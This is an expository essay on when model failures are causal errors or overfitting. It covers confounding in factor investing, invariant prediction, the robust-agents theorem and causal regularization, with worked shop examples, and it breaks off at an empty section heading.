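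His first simulation has the same structure as the drinks and sunglasses. A variable Z drives both X and Y, X has no effect on Y, and every noise term has variance 1. When he regresses Y on X using 5,000 observations, he gets a statistically significant slope, which goes away when he adds Z. López de Prado applies this to strategies that buy value shares and ignore momentum. Their estimated reward for value changes with the correlation between value and momentum, and can even change sign. Fund managers may then tell their clients that the market has stopped rewarding value, when in his view the product was defective from the start.

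López de Prado is just as critical of adding variables just to improve fit. The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French extended their three-factor model of share returns to five factors because the larger model explained average returns better. López de Prado replies that this is a good reason to choose a model for prediction, but a bad one if the model's coefficients are supposed to measure effects.

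López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, looked for the problem in the daily returns of the factors in 85 commercial Barra risk models. They ran an algorithm that infers a causal diagram from patterns of independence. According to the diagram, some factors are effects of the "growth" factor, so a model of growth should not adjust for them. Yet the model that included them had a higher adjusted R² (the share of variance explained, with a penalty for extra variables), at 8.5 per cent against 7.8 per cent without them. They also list 26 models in which adding a collider reverses the sign of a coefficient.

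The list is weaker evidence than it looks. It contains 13 results, each listed twice with identical numbers, for the long-term and short-term versions of the same risk model. Some reversals are tiny, such as a coefficient that goes from 0.0003 to −0.0003. López de Prado and Zoonekynd picked the cases because the sign changed, and describe the list as partial and illustrative, so it can't be used to estimate how often signs change. The "correct" coefficients are correct only if the algorithm found the right diagram, which it may not have done if the data omit a common cause. Finally, the regressions relate factors to each other, so they do not show that any fund lost money for this reason.

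Both men work for the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, and are promoting their own research programme, so they have a professional interest in the conclusion. Their view is not yet standard. *The quants who kicked the hornets' nest*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes the view's supporters as a small but influential group.

Their most quoted evidence is the record of an index that follows several popular factors in American shares. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 0.29 between May 2007 and December 2022. *The Factor Mirage* (2025), a short version of their argument on the CFA Institute's blog, Enterprising Investor, puts it at 0.17 since 2007. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, even before costs. But this record does little to distinguish a missing variable or wrong model form from overfitting. López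 de Prado himself notes that a type-A factor has an expected return of zero, so a record close to zero fits overfitting at least as well. It would also fit a third explanation, that other investors copied the strategies until the profits disappeared. A more useful test would check whether the published associations are still present in later data. If they have vanished, they may have been noise, or other investors may have traded them away. If they persist but change sign whenever some third variable changes its relation to the factor, that would be good evidence for a missing variable.

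*The Factor Mirage* claims that no portfolio can be efficient without causal factor models. The most direct reply is *Is Causality Necessary for Efficient Portfolios?* by Rodriguez Dominguez (2025), who works for a Spanish bank and has proposed a rival method of portfolio construction. He answers with the omitted-variable formula. If β and γ are both 1 and the ratio is −0.4, the fitted slope is 0.6, which is too small but has the right sign. A portfolio built on such estimates can still do well. He shows that its Sharpe ratio equals the best achievable one multiplied by the cosine of the risk-adjusted angle between the estimated and true expected returns. An angle of 30 degrees lowers the Sharpe ratio by about 13 per cent, and 60 degrees halves it. The portfolio loses money only beyond 90 degrees.

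This seems to refute the claim that causal models are *necessary*, but it is less reassuring about what happens in practice. In the same example, the sign reverses once the ratio falls below −1, and the algebra does not show how often the ratio stays above that level in real markets. Rodriguez Dominguez reports tests on shares and on 1,350 bonds in which the optimisation behaved well as long as the estimates pointed in roughly the right direction, but his opponents doubt that this condition holds. His framework also measures estimates against one fixed set of true returns, while López de Prado is worried about a relation between factors that changes after the model is fitted.

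The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In his 2023 book, López de Prado wrote that biased coefficients are no concern for investors who rely on predictions, and he recommended machine learning to people who want predictive power. That is hard to reconcile with the later claim about all portfolios. Enterprising Investor's *Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It holds that a model should represent any mechanism investors understand, such as debt forcing people to sell when prices fall, preferably with its delays and feedback. An association may still be worth using when investors do not understand the mechanism behind it.

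Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, point out that markets react to what people believe about them. If enough investors are convinced that a characteristic predicts returns, their buying can make it true for a while. With this kind of feedback, a diagram in which A causes B may be impossible to tell apart from one in which B causes A unless somebody intervenes. Their demonstration is a toy model borrowed from ecology, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. López de Prado had noted that a causal diagram can represent feedback by giving each variable a separate entry for each period. But that does not help when a variable has not yet changed in the available data. Once investors trade on a factor, their trades become one of the causes of its returns, and a researcher cannot estimate that influence from records made before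 anyone traded on it.

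## The case for calling it a failure of causal understanding

Two causal models can be impossible to tell apart even without feedback, as the shop's drinks and sunglasses show. Temperature drives the sales of both. Sunglasses sales (X) and drink sales (Y) each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. If all the noise is normal, these numbers and the averages describe the joint distribution completely. Now imagine a second shop where sunglasses really do sell drinks, perhaps because people who stop to try on a pair get thirsty. There X also has a variance of 2, and

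Y = 0.5X + noise of variance 1.5.

The variance of Y is 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2, and its covariance with X is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as before. In a third shop, Y influences X instead, with X = 0.5Y plus noise of variance 1.5, and the variances and covariance are again the same.

Statisticians call such models *observationally equivalent*. Any set of sales records is equally probable in all three shops, so ten million days of records would not favour one model over another. A held-out test cannot distinguish them either, because all three models give the same best prediction, 0.5X, with the same error of 1.5. A penalty on complexity might even favour the second or third model, since neither includes the temperature.

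The models differ in what happens when someone changes sunglasses sales, or when something disturbs them.

| Model | Expected Y when X happens to be 2 above average | Expected Y when someone sets X to 2 above average | Slope of Y on X once the variance of X rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature causes both | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| X causes Y | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The best argument for the causal label is that the fitted line can be free of overfitting, and well-specified in Steinhardt's sense, and still lead to the wrong decision. A shopkeeper who wants to discount sunglasses to sell more drinks needs the numbers in the third column, but the sales records determine only those in the second.

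The equivalence depends on the distributions being normal. Suppose instead that X is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and that Y is X plus independent noise with the same range. Y then varies over a range of width 2 at every value of X, but the range of X depends on Y. When Y is 2, X must be 1, and when Y is 0, X can be anything from −1 to 1. An analyst who assumes that an effect equals some function of its cause plus independent noise can infer from this that X is the cause. Without that assumption, the analyst can always construct a model that reproduces the data with Y as the cause.

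Choosing models by their fit can also lead to the wrong decision. Vincent (2026), in *Goodness of fit is not the objective in causal-first projects*, simulates an online shop that wants to know whether showing adverts to past visitors makes them spend more. In the simulation, an advert raises spending by 1.79 units, of which 0.8 is direct and 0.99 comes from drawing people back to the site. The first model uses everything that predicts spending, including activity on the site after the advert and an engagement score computed after the purchase. It fits the 4,000 simulated records much better than the second model but would lead the shop to conclude that the adverts do little or nothing. The second model uses only the advert and a measure of earlier visits. Its estimate is much closer to the true effect but still off, because earlier visits are only a rough sign of how keen people already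 were to buy. Vincent compared the models only on the data used to fit them, but argues that a better fit on held-out data would not have made the first model's estimate more reliable. That seems right, because the same system would have chosen which held-out customers saw the adverts.

### Experiments and second environments

The shopkeeper could test whether sunglasses sell drinks by flipping a coin each day. On heads, a discount raises sunglasses sales to 2 above average. On tails, the shop keeps most of the sunglasses in the back room, and sales fall to 2 below. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on the weather, heads and tails days are equally warm on average. If sunglasses sell drinks, expected drink sales are 2 higher on heads days (0.5 × 4). Otherwise the expected difference is zero. After 20 days of each kind, the typical error of this comparison is about 0.4, so forty days of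 experiment can distinguish the two cases, which ten million days of observation could not. This works only if the discount affects drink sales solely through sunglasses sales. If it also brings in people who came for a drink, the comparison will be misleading.

Data from a second environment can sometimes take the place of an experiment. Suppose changing fashions make sunglasses sales fluctuate more, raising the variance of u, the part of those sales unrelated to the weather, from 1 to 3. If temperature causes both kinds of sales, the variance of X rises to 4 while the covariance stays at 1, so the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If sunglasses sales cause drink sales, the same increase in the variance of X raises the covariance to 2, and the slope stays at 0.5. A few hundred days of data from each period would be enough to show the difference. This disturbance cannot distinguish the common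 cause from the model in which drink sales cause sunglasses sales, as the last column of the table shows. Distinguishing those two would require a disturbance to drink sales.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a general method. If a model includes all the direct causes of Y, the relation between those causes and Y stays the same when something changes the other variables. The method therefore tests, for every possible set of predictors, whether the regression of Y on that set has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in every environment. It discards the sets that fail and reports as causes only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

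Suppose the first shop opens a branch in a town that is 2 units warmer on average, and both branches have a thermometer. There are four sets to test.

| Predictors of drink sales | Comparison of the two towns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average sales are 2 higher in the hot town | Discard |
| Sunglasses sales | At the same sunglasses sales, drink sales are 1 higher in the hot town | Discard |
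| Temperature | Sales equal temperature plus the same noise in both | Keep |
| Sunglasses sales and temperature | The same, with a coefficient of 0 on sunglasses | Keep |

Temperature is the only variable in both surviving sets, so the method classifies it as a cause and leaves sunglasses unclassified. Without temperature measurements, only the first two sets would be available. Both would fail, so the method would not classify any variable as a cause.

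If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5 per cent of the time, the set of true causes passes with a probability of at least 95 per cent. When it passes, no variable outside it can appear in every passing set. This guarantees that the risk of reporting any false cause is at most 5 per cent, even if nobody knows what changed between the environments. The tradeoff is that the method often finds no causes. With a single environment, it never reports one, because the empty set always passes when there is no other environment to compare.

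The guarantee depends on the environment not acting directly on Y. If drinks are also cheaper in the hot town, people there buy more at any given temperature, and every set of predictors fails, including the correct one. The method can also give a wrong answer. Suppose drinks in the hot town are more expensive instead, by just enough to lower sales by 1 at every temperature. This cancels the difference of 1 in the second row of the table, sunglasses become the only predictor to pass, and the method wrongly identifies them as a cause of drink sales. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the method will identify only direct or indirect causes of Y even when the model is wrong. Those assumptions must exclude coincidences like this one, but in a small sample an approximate coincidence would be enough to cause the error.

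Whether an environment acts on Y is often debatable in real data. Peters and colleagues split records on 4,739 American school pupils by whether they lived more or less than ten miles from a four-year college, and looked for causes of completing a degree. The method selected two, the pupil's test score and having a father without a degree. This analysis assumes that distance has no direct influence on who gets a degree, but pupils who live nearby may find college cheaper because they can stay at home, which would violate the assumption. The assumption is easier to defend in their other example, on yeast genes, because the experimenters knew which gene they had deleted and could leave out deletions of the target. Separate deletion experiments confirmed six of the eight links that the method selected.

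### How often a correlation is causal

Mistaking correlation for causation matters much more if most stable correlations are not causal, as the essayist Gwern argues in *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*. People tend to think of three explanations for a correlation between A and B: A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. A causal link seems likely because two of the three are causal, but the third covers many possibilities, since any number of other variables could be the common cause. Gwern expects that as a network of causes grows, correlations multiply faster than causal relationships, and the causal share of correlations shrinks towards zero. Gwern proposes a simulation to test this but admits to being unable to prove it.

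Ilya Shpitser, the causal inference researcher who commented on Steinhardt's post, supplied a formal version at Gwern's request. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. A causes B if following the arrows forwards leads from A to B. A and B will usually correlate if they are connected by any path, whichever way its arrows point, that doesn't pass through a collider, where two arrows meet head to head. Every causal path meets this condition, so causally related pairs cannot outnumber connected ones. Shpitser adds that there are many more connecting paths than causal ones, though he did not know of anyone who had calculated the exact numbers.

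However, the number of paths differs from the number of pairs, and the number of causal pairs depends on the network's shape as well as its size. If temperature drives the sales of 20 products, there are 20 causal pairs and 190 pairs of products that correlate only because of temperature, so about a tenth of the correlations are causal. With 100 products, the share falls to 2 per cent. But in a chain of any length where each variable causes the next, every correlated pair is causal. The same is true if every variable affects all the later ones, which is a problem for Gwern, who thinks that real causal networks are dense. Shpitser also points out, without relying on the network's shape, that A often has a weak effect on B alongside a much stronger non-causal connection through an unobserved common cause. The correlation is then a poor guide to the size of the effect, and possibly to its direction,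 even though the effect is real.

Gwern also cites Fraker and Maynard (1987), who compared ordinary regression estimates with randomised results for two job programmes. By Gwern's rough count, 0 of 12 estimates were reasonably close to the experimental result for one programme, and 4 of 12 were for the other. Gwern admits that such comparisons are rare, and two programmes are too few to establish a general rate.

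One reply to Gwern is that causation can also exist without correlation, because the effects of different causes can cancel out. An air conditioner that works hardest on the hottest days can keep a room at the same temperature all summer. Records from that room would show no correlation between cooling and room temperature, even though the cooling keeps the temperature steady. Shpitser agrees that this is a real problem. Effects would almost never cancel exactly if their sizes were random, but he says that "Nature does not pick randomly" and suggests that feedback in biology may produce this cancellation systematically.

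This reply means that the absence of a correlation is weak evidence that there is no effect. It does not make correlations better evidence of causation. An effect that cancels out produces no correlation, which if anything lowers the causal share of the correlations that remain. Cancellation can also cause the search for invariant relations to miss causes. In an example from Peters and colleagues, one variable raises Y by one unit directly and lowers it by one unit through a second variable. Fixing either variable at its average value leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the method finds neither cause.

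### Whether robust prediction needs a causal model

Steinhardt's proposed test is whether a model predicts well in a wide variety of situations, which include roughly any distribution that a reasonable "what if" could produce. He calls predicting well across all of them counterfactual reasoning, and treats causal reasoning as one type of it, usually concerned with interventions. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model to do this, because we typically do not observe the counterfactual worlds. He also mentions that some people define a causal relationship as a robust correlation.

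Shpitser's example of siblings' eye colours is a good argument against that definition, but it does not refute Steinhardt, who was only reporting it. A rule that predicts one sibling's eye colour from the other's would pass tests in any number of countries and generations, but it would fail in a world where someone changes one sibling's eye colour. Steinhardt's standard can include such worlds, so whether the rule passes depends on which worlds are included.

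Shpitser also denied that causal reasoning is a type of counterfactual reasoning. He thinks the two overlap, but neither contains the other. He gives missing data as an example of counterfactual reasoning that isn't causal, such as asking what people who skipped a survey question would have answered. He cites the work of the statistician Philip Dawid, who analyses causes in terms of decisions, as an example of causal reasoning that isn't counterfactual. This part of the disagreement seems to be mostly about words, since Steinhardt uses "counterfactual" for any robust inference across many distributions.

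Shpitser's other, more serious objection concerns how anyone would meet Steinhardt's standard for judging models. He does not see how counterfactuals get around mis-specification, because anyone answering a counterfactual question still has to specify a model and can get it wrong. He suggests methods that tolerate some such errors. For example, a *doubly robust* estimate of a survey average combines a model of people's answers with a model of who responds. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either model is right.

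Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that robust prediction requires causal knowledge once the variety of worlds is wide enough. Their agent sees some variables and then makes a decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and on the state of the world. The agent's *regret* is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. If the agent has zero regret under a large enough set of changes to the world, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct the whole causal diagram, with its probabilities, for every variable that affects the payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

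A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the idea behind the proof, which can also be applied to the shop. Suppose that ordering extra drinks earns £1 if demand is high and loses £1 if it is low, while ordering none earns nothing. The agent is told that demand will be forced low with probability q, and that otherwise sunglasses sales will be forced high. Let p be the probability of high demand when sunglasses sales are forced high. Ordering then earns (1 − q)(2p − 1) − q on average, so the agent should stop ordering once q exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). If an observer raises q step by step and the agent stops at 0.375, then p must be 0.8. If sunglasses had no effect and demand were high on half of all days, the agent would stop as soon as q rose above zero. By repeating this with other pairs of interventions, and working back from the payoff through each layer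 of causes, the observer can fill in the whole diagram.

The conditions are demanding:

- The agent must do well under every intervention that changes a variable without regard to the others, such as fixing it or shifting it by a set amount, and under every random mixture of such interventions. This includes changes to variables that the agent cannot see.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
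- Its decision does not affect the world, except through the payoff itself. This covers prediction but not, for example, driving.
- The best policy is not the same in every possible world.
- The result holds for "almost all" tasks. The exceptions are finely tuned ones, such as a task where some variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since removed the third condition by proving a version for agents whose actions affect their environment. An objection to the second condition, raised in the LessWrong summary, is that real agents have to discover through their senses that the world has changed. One of the theorem's authors replied in the comments that this is strictly harder than being told, so an agent that can do it must also have learned the causal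 model. The reply is logically correct, but it makes the premise harder to satisfy. In the shop example, an agent that sees nothing and does not know q cannot order correctly both when q is 0.3 and when it is 0.4, and in such cases there is no agent for the theorem to apply to.

The same post objects to the term "world model". The theorem shows that an observer can extract a causal diagram from the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains such a diagram or uses it to decide. Describing the same situation with different variables would also yield a different diagram. Richens and Everitt do describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so the dispute is more about the title than the theorem.

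An agent that must be robust to a smaller set of changes needs less causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect that such an agent would still reveal some of the causal diagram, but they don't prove how much. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests a hierarchy in which abilities such as adapting to new settings or to new tasks require different degrees of causal knowledge. It also proves that an agent that cares only about the immediate result can act optimally without learning how likely each action is to lead to each new state. The eye-colour rule is consistent with this, since it is robust to every change except an intervention on the eyes it predicts from or the eyes it predicts.

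The theorem probably supports the causal label best when combined with observational equivalence. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, so a proof that some data cannot reveal a causal diagram is also a proof that no training method can guarantee robustness from those data. In the shop example, suppose a learner has seen only the sales records and must predict drink sales after someone sets sunglasses sales at random, with the usual variance of 2. The best rule is a slope of 0 if temperature causes both and 0.5 if sunglasses sales increase drink sales. A slope of b adds 2b² to the squared error in the first case and 2(0.5 − b)² in the second. A slope of 0.25 adds 0.125 in both cases, and no other rule has a smaller worst case, however many records the learner sees from the same source.

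### Where the label does not fit

The straight line fitted to x² fails without any causal mistake, because the diagram x → y is correct and the missing knowledge is about the shape of the curve. A wrong form like this can even make causal methods give wrong results. The best line is much steeper for inputs from 2 to 3 than for inputs from 0 to 1, so a search for invariant linear relations across these two environments would discard x, the only cause. The same search with an x² term would keep it. Peters and colleagues discuss errors of this kind and argue that they tend to make the method reject every model rather than name false causes.

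The eye-colour rule poses the opposite problem, because its predictions stay accurate without any causal understanding. A lack of causal understanding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of failure.

Calling the problem a failure of causal understanding can also be too crude, as the biopsy images show. If causal understanding means relying only on features that would change the outcome when someone changed them, the students should have dropped both the light and the texture of the tissue. Moving the lamp does not cure the patient, and neither does retouching a photograph to make the tissue look healthy. Disease causes the texture, and a classifier limited to causes of disease would have almost nothing in the image to work with. The texture is still a good feature because disease changes tissue in the same way in every laboratory, while the link between disease and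 light came from how one group of pathologists took its photographs.

Defenders of the causal view can reply that they meant a model of how the whole data set arose, not a list of causes. The theorem of Richens and Everitt concerns models of that kind. A diagram of such a model would have one arrow from disease to texture and another from batch to light, and it would show that the batches coincide with disease only because of how the pathologists organised their work. Anyone with this diagram could tell which feature would fail in another laboratory before seeing any images from it. The students could not have worked this out from their own images, but they could have asked the pathologists how they took the photographs.

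## How far confounding and overfitting are the same mathematical error

A small sample and a hidden common cause can distort a regression through the same term of the same formula. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, considers a linear model with several inputs,

Y = Xa + E,

where a lists the true effects of the inputs X, and E is everything else that influences Y. Least squares, which minimises the squared error without any penalty, estimates these effects as

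â = a + Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XE.

Here Σ_XX contains the variances and covariances of the inputs, and Σ_XE contains their covariances with E. With a single input, the error term is Cov(X, E)/Var(X), so it is zero when X and E are uncorrelated.

The covariance between X and E can differ from zero because they correlate by chance in a small sample, which is overfitting in the narrow sense, or because they share a hidden common cause, which is confounding. The formula contains only this covariance, whatever its cause, so a technique that reduces the error in the first case may also reduce it in the second.

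Theorem 1 in *Causal Regularization* gives conditions under which the two errors have the same distribution. It compares a sample of n cases without confounding to unlimited data in which ℓ independent hidden sources influence both X and E. Each source has a random weight m in X and a random weight c in E. With one input, the covariances are

- small sample: (x₁e₁ + … + xₙeₙ)/n
- hidden sources: m₁c₁ + … + m_ℓc_ℓ

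Both are sums of products of independent random numbers. If there are as many sources as cases, and the weights have the same distribution as the rescaled data, the two sums have the same distribution. The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Someone who saw only the covariances of X and Y could not tell whether the error came from a sample of 50 or from 50 hidden sources. In this model, confounding gets weaker as the number of sources, ℓ, grows. The typical correlation between X and E is about 1/√ℓ, or 0.14 for 50 sources and 0.014 for 5,000.

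This happens because the weights in X are unrelated to the weights in E, so the contributions of different sources mostly cancel. In the shop that sells drinks and sunglasses, temperature is a single strong source, and nothing cancels it. Janzing asks readers not to quote the claim that ordinary penalties reduce confounding without mentioning its strong assumptions.

### A penalty that cross-validation would reject

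The best-known penalty is *ridge regression*, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared error. Statisticians normally use it to reduce sampling error, and the best λ then shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Janzing proposes keeping the penalty even with unlimited data.

A fourth version of the shop shows how this can help. Sunglasses sales again have a variance of 2, but now each extra unit really does raise drink sales by 0.25. Warm weather raises the sales of both, which adds another 0.25 to the fitted slope. Least squares therefore gives 0.5, and the covariance of the two kinds of sales is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With unlimited data, the ridge slope is

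Cov(X, Y)/(Var(X) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ),

so a penalty of 2 gives exactly 0.25, the true effect.

Cross-validation on the shop's own records would not choose this penalty. If drink sales also have a variance of 2, as before, a rule with slope b has an expected squared error of 1.5 + 2(b − 0.5)² on new records from the same shop, which is lowest at a slope of 0.5, where the penalty is 0. But if someone sets sunglasses sales at random, with the usual variance, the error is 1.625 + 2(b − 0.25)², which is lowest at a slope of 0.25.

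| Penalty | Slope | Error on new records | Error when someone sets sunglasses sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.625 | 1.625 |

The fourth shop's records can't be distinguished from those of the other three, so they would also fit a true effect of 0 or 0.5. A penalty of 2 is right only if confounding happens to account for half of the slope.

### Estimating the confounding from the inputs

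With one input, the data give no information about the right penalty. With many inputs, Janzing uses a method from Janzing and Schölkopf (2018), *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*. Some weighted combinations of the inputs, or *directions*, vary much more than others. In the random-mixing model, the error that confounding adds to a direction's weight is inversely proportional to the direction's standard deviation, so it is typically four times as large for a standard deviation of 0.5 as for one of 2. The true effects show no such pattern, because the model draws them without regard to the variances. Unusually large regression weights on low-variance directions are therefore a sign of confounding.

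The method uses this pattern to estimate what share of the coefficients' squared length is due to confounding. Janzing then raises the penalty until the squared length has fallen by that share. He does the same with the lasso, which penalises the coefficients' absolute sizes instead of their squares.

He tested both on simulated data with 30 inputs, drawing the strength of the true effects, the confounding and the noise at random in each run. He measured error as the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients, divided by the sum of that squared distance and the squared length of the true coefficients. Perfect estimates score 0, and setting every coefficient to zero scores 0.5. A run counts as a success if its error is at least 0.05 below both 0.5 and the score of the unpenalised regression, and as a failure if its error is 0.05 above either.

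| Method | Confounding, 1,000 samples: success / failure | No confounding, 50 samples: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, penalty from estimated confounding | 69% / 8% | 63% / 11% |
| Ridge, penalty from cross-validation | 8% / 56% | 65% / 21% |
| Lasso, penalty from estimated confounding | 55% / 13% | 61% / 16% |
| Lasso, penalty from cross-validation | 15% / 54% | 72% / 15% |

In the confounded runs, cross-validation had 1,000 samples and so chose almost no penalty. Its results must have stayed close to those of the unpenalised regression. Most of its failures were therefore probably runs in which confounding was so strong that setting every coefficient to zero would have been more accurate. Without confounding, the methods did about equally well, which supports the idea that one technique can treat both confounding and overfitting. However, the simulated data come from the kind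 of model that the method assumes. Janzing also reports that the cross-validation software's default settings gave stronger penalties, and that he increased the number of iterations to get closer to the optimum.

Real data with known effects are hard to find, so he used two data sets where hiding a variable creates confounding. In the first, from an optical device, a laptop shows a webcam picture of nine pixels and a light sensor in front of the screen measures the brightness. A random voltage controls two small lamps, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. Leaving the voltage out of the data makes it a hidden common cause. In three of the twelve cases there was no error to correct. In the other nine, the method clearly improved on cross-validation three times and never did worse.

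The second data set records 11 ingredients of red wines and the taste scores people gave them. Alcohol has the largest coefficient and correlates with other ingredients, so leaving it out distorts their coefficients. The error was about 0.8 with cross-validation, 0.45 with his ridge method and 0.35 with his lasso method. Both methods are a large improvement, but setting every coefficient to zero would have given an error of 0.5, so the ridge result only just counts as a success by his own standard. The comparison also treats the regression with alcohol as the true causal model, which nobody has confirmed by experiment.

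### A bound for more general models

Janzing extends the analogy to non-linear models with a *causal generalisation bound*. Ordinary generalisation bounds limit how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training sample, with a looser limit for richer classes of models. His bound does the same for the step from observation to intervention:

error under intervention ≤ error on observational data + b·√(V·t·(k + 1)/ℓ)

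Here V is the variance that the ℓ hidden sources add directly to Y, and b limits how far the models in the class can be from the relation that would hold without this addition. The number t, which is above 1, sets the confidence level. The *correlation dimension* k measures the number of independent ways the models can correlate with the hidden sources. For linear models it is at most the number of inputs.

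Suppose V and b are 1, t is 2 and k is 30. The last term is then 0.14 with 3,100 hidden sources, but 1.4 with only 31, which is more than the total variance the sources add. The bound is therefore informative only when the hidden sources far outnumber the ways the model can pick them up. It also requires the sources to influence Y in a random direction. Nobody observes ℓ, k or b in practice, and Janzing expects the result to give qualitative insight more than usable numbers.

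### One strong common cause

A single strong common cause can make the method fail completely. Suppose temperature affects the sales of 20 products, each with its own independent noise, and all these influences have a variance of 1. Someone uses these sales to predict drink sales, which depend on temperature but not on the products. Least squares gives each product a coefficient of 1/21, which is entirely due to confounding.

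The confounding now lies in the direction with the most variance, in which all 20 products rise and fall together. This direction has a variance of 21, while all the directions at right angles to it have a variance of 1. Ridge regression multiplies the weight on a direction of variance v by v/(v + λ), so a penalty of 2 reduces the false weight by only 9 per cent. The method for choosing the penalty also fails, because it detects confounding by large weights on low-variance directions. There are none here, so it estimates the confounding strength as exactly zero. Janzing assumes that the drinks depend on a random mixture of the sources, which excludes this case because they depend on the one source that all the products share. But the sales records are not enough to check this assumption.

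The approach of Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* seems better suited to this situation. They estimate hidden factors from the variation that many inputs share, then adjust for those factors. Where the adjustment leaves too little independent variation in some direction to estimate an effect, they exclude that direction or shrink its coefficients. In data on Alzheimer's disease, the estimated factors recovered much of the adjustment that spinal fluid measurements would give. But Raykov and colleagues warn that even when many inputs share a hidden cause, determining their effects generally requires further assumptions.

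Even when the random-mixing model is right, the strength of confounding is hard to estimate. Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues prove in *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (2022) that the method of Janzing and Schölkopf is generally biased unless the samples greatly outnumber the inputs. One quantity in the formula is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n) for d inputs and n samples. With 30 inputs, that factor is 1.03 for 1,000 samples and 2 for 60 samples. They derive a corrected version, but it too needs the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. If the variance is the same in every direction, the data contain no information about the strength of confounding.

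### When causal learning needs a stronger penalty

Janzing conjectured that causal models generally need stronger penalties than predictive ones. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, worked out when this is true. Let g be the coefficients that least squares finds with unlimited data, a the true effects and c = g − a the part due to confounding. They define confounding strength as

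ζ = (c · g)/(g · g),

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. With one input, ζ is simply the share of the fitted slope that comes from confounding. The table applies this to shops that all have a fitted slope of 0.5 and a variance of 2 for the input.

| True effect | Added by confounding | ζ | Best penalty with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −2/3, which enlarges the slope |
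| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Infinite |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Infinite, which gives 0 and not −0.25 |

Vankadara and colleagues distinguish three regimes, all of which appear here. If ζ is between 0 and 1, the fitted coefficients point in roughly the right direction but overstate the effects, so shrinking them helps. If ζ is 1 or more, predicting no effect is better than using the observational data. If ζ is negative, confounding hides part of the effect, so the best causal penalty is weaker than the best predictive one.

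The proof that positive confounding calls for a stronger penalty has a simple core when all input directions have equal variance, which is the case they analyse. Suppose that a penalty shrinks the coefficients, on average, to a fraction s of their unpenalised size. Apart from a constant, and in units where the inputs have a variance of 1, the causal error is then

predictive error − 2(1 − s) · ζ · (g · g).

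At the penalty that minimizes predictive error, a little more shrinkage leaves that error almost unchanged. If ζ is positive, the extra shrinkage also makes the second term more negative, so the causal error falls. The best penalty for causal learning is then stronger than the best one for prediction. Fitting the training data exactly is therefore never the best choice for causal learning when ζ is positive, even though it can be harmless for prediction (benign overfitting).

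The remaining step is to show that ζ is positive. Vankadara and colleagues assume *independent causal mechanisms*, which here means that the direction of the true effects is unrelated to the direction of the confounding. When there are many inputs, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so a · c is close to zero and c · g is close to c · c, which cannot be negative. Under this assumption, the conjecture is correct whenever there is any confounding.

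The assumption is doubtful when someone chooses a treatment with its effect in mind. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, a simple comparison will understate its benefit, as in the first row of the table, and any penalty will make the understatement worse. A penalty can be useless even when the confounding is not very strong. By the condition that Vankadara and colleagues derive, the best causal penalty is zero or negative once ζ falls below about −0.12, assuming ten samples per input and equal amounts of signal and noise.

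Vankadara and colleagues' formulas for the best penalty assume that all input directions have equal variance. Rendsburg and colleagues, who are the same four authors, show that the data contain no information about ζ in exactly this case. Vankadara and colleagues expect their proofs to extend to unequal variances but leave this for future work.

### When a penalty creates confounding

Stronger penalties can make confounding worse when the common cause is already in the data. In the first shop, adding the true temperature to the regression reduced the coefficient on sunglasses to 0. With unlimited data and a penalty of λ on the temperature coefficient only, the coefficient on sunglasses becomes 0.5λ/(0.5 + λ). A penalty of 0.5 brings back half of the false slope, because the coefficient on sunglasses now includes some of the weather's influence.

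*Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference (2025)* calls this problem *regularization-induced confounding* when it arises in a regression that penalises the recorded background variables but not the treatment. It argues that no such penalty is likely to work well in practice. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules (2026)* describes the same risk for flexible models built from decision trees. One of its remedies is to give the model an estimate of each person's probability of receiving the treatment, which makes the model less likely to attribute the influence of background variables to the treatment. The advice to regularise more for causal purposes therefore applies, at best, to unrecorded common causes.

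### Setting the penalty from environments or interventions

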